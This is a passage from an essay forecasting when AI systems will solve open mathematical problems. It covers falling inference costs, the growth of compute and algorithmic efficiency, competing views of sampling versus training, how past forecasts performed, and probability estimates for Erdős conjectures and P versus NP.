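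The computing budget seldom determines whether a particular famous problem gets solved. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Binder estimates that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations cost $2.7 million, about 0.03% of that amount. Spending as much on each of 4,000 problems would cost $10.8 billion, so the budget does limit how many problems a company can attempt at that scale. Most problems need far less. Binder estimates that the average successful solution costs about $110, and assumes that a mathematician would need at least 0.37 years of full-time research to get the same result.

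Checking will almost certainly succeed for a complete Lean proof of an agreed statement, but it is slow and may not succeed for a claim about what a drug does in patients. Forecasters also have to define what counts as a solution. They could agree on everything that happened in 2026 and still disagree about whether "AI solved a Millennium Prize problem", because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof allows an outside force on the fluid and Alpöge guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis.

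### From $1 million to $300

If some model can already solve a problem at a high price, a forecaster can estimate when the solution will become cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell about 13-fold a year. If a cost falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

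ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(r).

The Erdős benchmark has a limit of $300 per problem. A fall from $1 million to $300 is a factor of about 3,333. With r = 13, the fall takes 8.11/2.56, or about 3.2 years, so a problem that AI could solve for $1 million in December 2026 would cost $300 to solve in early 2030.

Other estimates of r give quite different dates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall five- to tenfold a year. It also cites an earlier study in which the cost of a correct answer fell much faster on MATH 500 than on the harder AIME 2024.

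| What researchers measured | Fall in cost per year | Years from $1 million to $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MATH 500 | 24.5 times | 2.5 |
| Mathematics benchmarks (Roodman and Bye) | 16 to 19 times | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| All five benchmarks (Roodman and Bye) | 13 times | 3.2 |
| Benchmark performance in general (*The Price of Progress*) | 5 to 10 times | 3.5 to 5.0 |
| Correct answers on AIME 2024 | 3.23 times | 6.9 |

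The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls more slowly as that level gets older. Roodman and Bye found that it drops by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability. If the decline slows steadily over those two years and then stays at 32% a quarter, the $1 million solution would cost about $2,900 after two years, compared with $5,900 if the cost fell 13-fold every year. Because the cost falls more slowly after that, it would take 3.5 years in total to reach $300.

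The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score keeps changing, so the 13-fold fall is not evidence that samples can replace training. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* attributes falling prices to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. A buyer who kept using o3 would have seen a much smaller fall.

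Going from benchmark questions to open problems is also a big step. A reader commenting on the article argues that the full price of useful work includes retries, verifiers and the person who approves the result, and that this price probably falls much more slowly. If an expert charges $10,000 to check a proof written in ordinary language, a proof that costs $300 to produce still costs $10,300 in total.

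### How fast each budget grows

The cost calculation assumes that a model can already solve the problem. If no model has solved it, the forecaster needs to know what limits AI and how quickly that limit is changing.

If inference is the limit, the supply of chips matters most. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

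Newer chips are also better at running agents than their raw speed suggests. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Open problems may not get a constant share of this capacity, though. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so companies may prefer to sell their capacity rather than use it on open problems.

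If training limits which open problems AI can solve, counting chips is a poor way to forecast when it will solve one. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in a post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, explains that laboratories need computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. More chips can therefore speed up progress without making any single training run larger.

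MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tries to measure how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. An older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, was that the pretraining computation needed fell about threefold a year. For models from 2023 to 2025, and including post-training, MIRI finds that the computation needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

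The table shows how long each trend would take to supply a thousandfold increase:

| What limits progress | Growth per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, measured by computing capacity | 2.6 times | 7.2 |
| Inference, measured by capacity to run agents | 4.6 times | 4.5 |
| Training, at the older rate of algorithmic progress | 3 times | 6.3 |
| Training, at MIRI's rates | 16 to 60 times | 1.7 to 2.5 |

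The last row is probably too optimistic for an unsolved problem. MIRI measures the resources developers need to match an ability that some model already has. This is easier than creating a new ability, partly because the newer model can be trained on the older one's answers.

Forecasters could instead follow pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to figures OpenAI published for its models. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

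Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that broader measures of capability did not accelerate nearly as much, so it would be a mistake to expect AI to solve open problems seven times as fast too. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 149 for o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

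Outsiders also see new models late. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on the same index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 179.4, and by then an internal model had reached 186.3. A model that only its developer can use may already be able to solve a problem that every public model fails.

### The date each view predicts

Suppose that in December 2026, solving a problem requires a thousandfold improvement from better models, more inference or both. Also assume that a laboratory gives the problem a constant share of its computing capacity, which grows 4.6-fold a year, and that models improve steadily by one generation a year.

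On the sampling view, each generation reduces the number of attempts needed by about the same factor. If that factor is five, the two trends together give a 23-fold improvement each year, and AI solves the problem after 2.2 years.

Supporters of the training view would ask which generation of models will first be able to produce the missing idea. If it is the third, the problem will be solved after three years, and the number of attempts will hardly matter.

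On the third view, each generation will make better use of inference than the last. If the saving is fivefold in the first year, 25-fold in the second and 125-fold in the third, then that saving and the growth in capacity together let AI solve the problem after 1.8 years.

| View | Both budgets grow | Models stop improving | Inference stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More samples can replace training | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 | Spring 2031 |
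| Training decides which problems a model can solve | End of 2029 | Never | End of 2029 |
| Training makes extra inference more useful | Autumn 2028 | After mid-2031, or never | Spring 2029 |

The savings per generation are invented, so the dates mean little. But while both budgets grow, the three views can easily give dates within about a year of one another, so a forecaster could get the date right while holding the wrong view. Their dates diverge only when one budget stalls or when somebody suddenly spends far more than the trend.

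Models are still improving, although 机器之心 reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. On the training view, a six-week postponement at every laboratory would delay the solution by about six weeks, whereas on the sampling view a laboratory could make up for the lost time by spending more on inference.

A sudden increase in spending is easier to arrange. If the laboratory usually spends $1,000 on such a problem, a thousandfold increase costs $1 million, which a large company can afford immediately. Under the sampling view, that spending should produce a solution in December 2026, while under the training view it would be wasted. The growth of the world's chip supply is therefore a poor guide to when AI will solve one famous problem, though it is a better guide to how many problems AI will solve.

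### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most earlier forecasts about AI and mathematics underestimated how fast progress would be. Which number a forecaster should correct depends on whether they misjudged the models or the budgets.

The error in one early forecast can be split cleanly between better models and more attempts per question. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, whose forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% in mid-2022. Google's Minerva scored about 34% with one answer per question, and about 50% when the most common of many answers was chosen. The better model therefore accounts for about 21 points of the error, and the larger sample budget for about 17.

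Forecasters expected AI to take decades longer than it did to solve a Millennium Prize problem. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when AI would be able to do various tasks. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within about 27 years, or by around 2050, and a 50% chance of it proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals within about 22 years. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years after the survey.

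Large budgets explain part of that error, since few people in 2023 would have imagined 10,000 agents working on one problem. But the forecast was also far too late for journal theorems, where budgets were small. GPT-6 Astra settled two journal-worthy Erdős conjectures for less than $300 an attempt, while four slightly older models failed on both under the same limit. The surveyed researchers therefore seem mainly to have underestimated how fast models would improve.

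Reasoning models, which appeared about a year after the survey, are the most likely reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability, including one for mathematics, and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Anyone who extended the older trend would have predicted a date that was too late, even with perfect knowledge of the problems.

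Correcting for this may not have been enough. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026, higher than expected from the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI warns that this is a single data point.

Mathematicians who looked at the problems themselves made similar mistakes. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, Terence Tao expected that AI would not solve its hardest problems for at least several years. Timothy Gowers thought that getting even one of them right was well beyond the systems of the time, and he was probably close to correct, since the best models then solved under 2% of the benchmark. Tao's forecast was too slow, as Claude Fable 5 solved almost 90% of the corrected problems nineteen months later, even in Tier 4.

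Sample budgets probably explain little of Tao's error, because Epoch AI's standard test allows one answer and a million tokens per question. The models improved faster than Tao expected. He may also have overestimated how hard the problems would be for a machine, since a problem can be hard for people mainly because few of them know the relevant literature.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. That estimate went wrong for yet another reason: many of the benchmark's problems were faulty.

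One prediction has held up better. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed on Epoch AI's podcast the possibility that AI could remain very strong on some mathematical problems and weak on others for a long time. AI has since settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet OpenAI had results for only 9% of the problems in its October project. Less than a year is too short to tell whether this unevenness will last, but a forecast that AI would master all of mathematics at once would have been less accurate.

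### Problems that are still open

New forecasts can start from Binder's count, in which people and AI systems resolved 95 of the 300 most-discussed problems in about half a year. If they keep resolving the same share of the remaining problems every half-year, they will resolve about half of the 205 left by December 2027.

The first problems solved were probably the easiest, so the same models would solve the rest more slowly. But the models will also improve. A reasonable first guess is therefore that a typical problem on the list has a 50% chance of being solved by the end of 2027, though the true chance could be much higher or lower.

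The Erdős benchmark supports a narrower forecast. On 29 October, 51 of its 68 conjectures were open. About 22 of the 51 would remain open at the end of 2027 if solutions came at the pace of Binder's list, or about seven if they came at the pace of the benchmark's first two months, when 17 conjectures were solved. The higher estimate is more credible because many of those 17 solutions came from one OpenAI release, and companies may not repeat such a release every two months.

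P versus NP is a much harder case. It asks whether a computer can quickly find a solution to every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and it was still open in early December 2026. Treating it as a typical problem on Binder's list gives about a 50% chance of a resolution by December 2027. The rate before 2026 was about 1% a year. A forecaster who thinks there is one chance in four that P versus NP behaves like the typical problem should say

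0.25 × 52% + 0.75 × 1% ≈ 14%.

With one chance in two, the answer is about 26%.

The four conditions help to choose between those figures. OpenAI's agents already attempted the problem in September, when they tried all the open Millennium problems. A rich company could pay for a very large effort, and Lean could check a complete proof once experts agreed on the formal statement. Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore about whether a solution is within the models' reach. The September failure is only weak evidence for the lower figure, because OpenAI moved its agents to Navier–Stokes within days.

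More precise forecasts would need information that only the companies have, especially how close the failed attempts came. If ten attempts all stop at the same missing lemma, the problem could be solved as soon as someone proves that lemma. If they all fail at the first step, the problem may require a much better model.

### Expensive solutions as advance notice

A forecaster learns more from a success than from a failure. Once a model has solved a problem for $1 million, AI can certainly solve it, and under all three views the price of similar solutions should fall. The views differ only on whether more efficient sampling or better training will lower the price most.

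OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which cost roughly $2.7 million, shows how far in advance we can forecast when such results will become affordable. If the cost of solving a similarly hard problem falls 13-fold a year from September 2026, it will be about $208,000 in September 2027, $16,000 a year later and $300 in spring 2030. If it falls fivefold a year, it will not reach $300 until spring 2032. At either rate, many individuals will be able to do within about six years what only a few companies can do in 2026.

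At the 13-fold rate, spending ten times as much at the start gives about 11 months' more notice. A laboratory willing to pay $3 million can therefore see about three and a half years in advance what $300 will buy, but only if the model's results keep improving at such large budgets. Tillman expects laboratories to get better at compute extrapolation, through better handling of long contexts and larger teams of agents, which would make expensive previews more informative.

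To test such a prediction, a forecaster needs new problems of similar difficulty. The Navier–Stokes proof may be in later models' training data, so they could reproduce it with little compute without being able to solve anything equally hard.

The starting price also has to include failed attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, each attempt costs $10,000, and its developer announces only the successful one. The expected cost of a solution is then $1 million, which will take 3.2 years to fall to $300. A forecaster who starts from $10,000 will expect it to take about 1.4 years.
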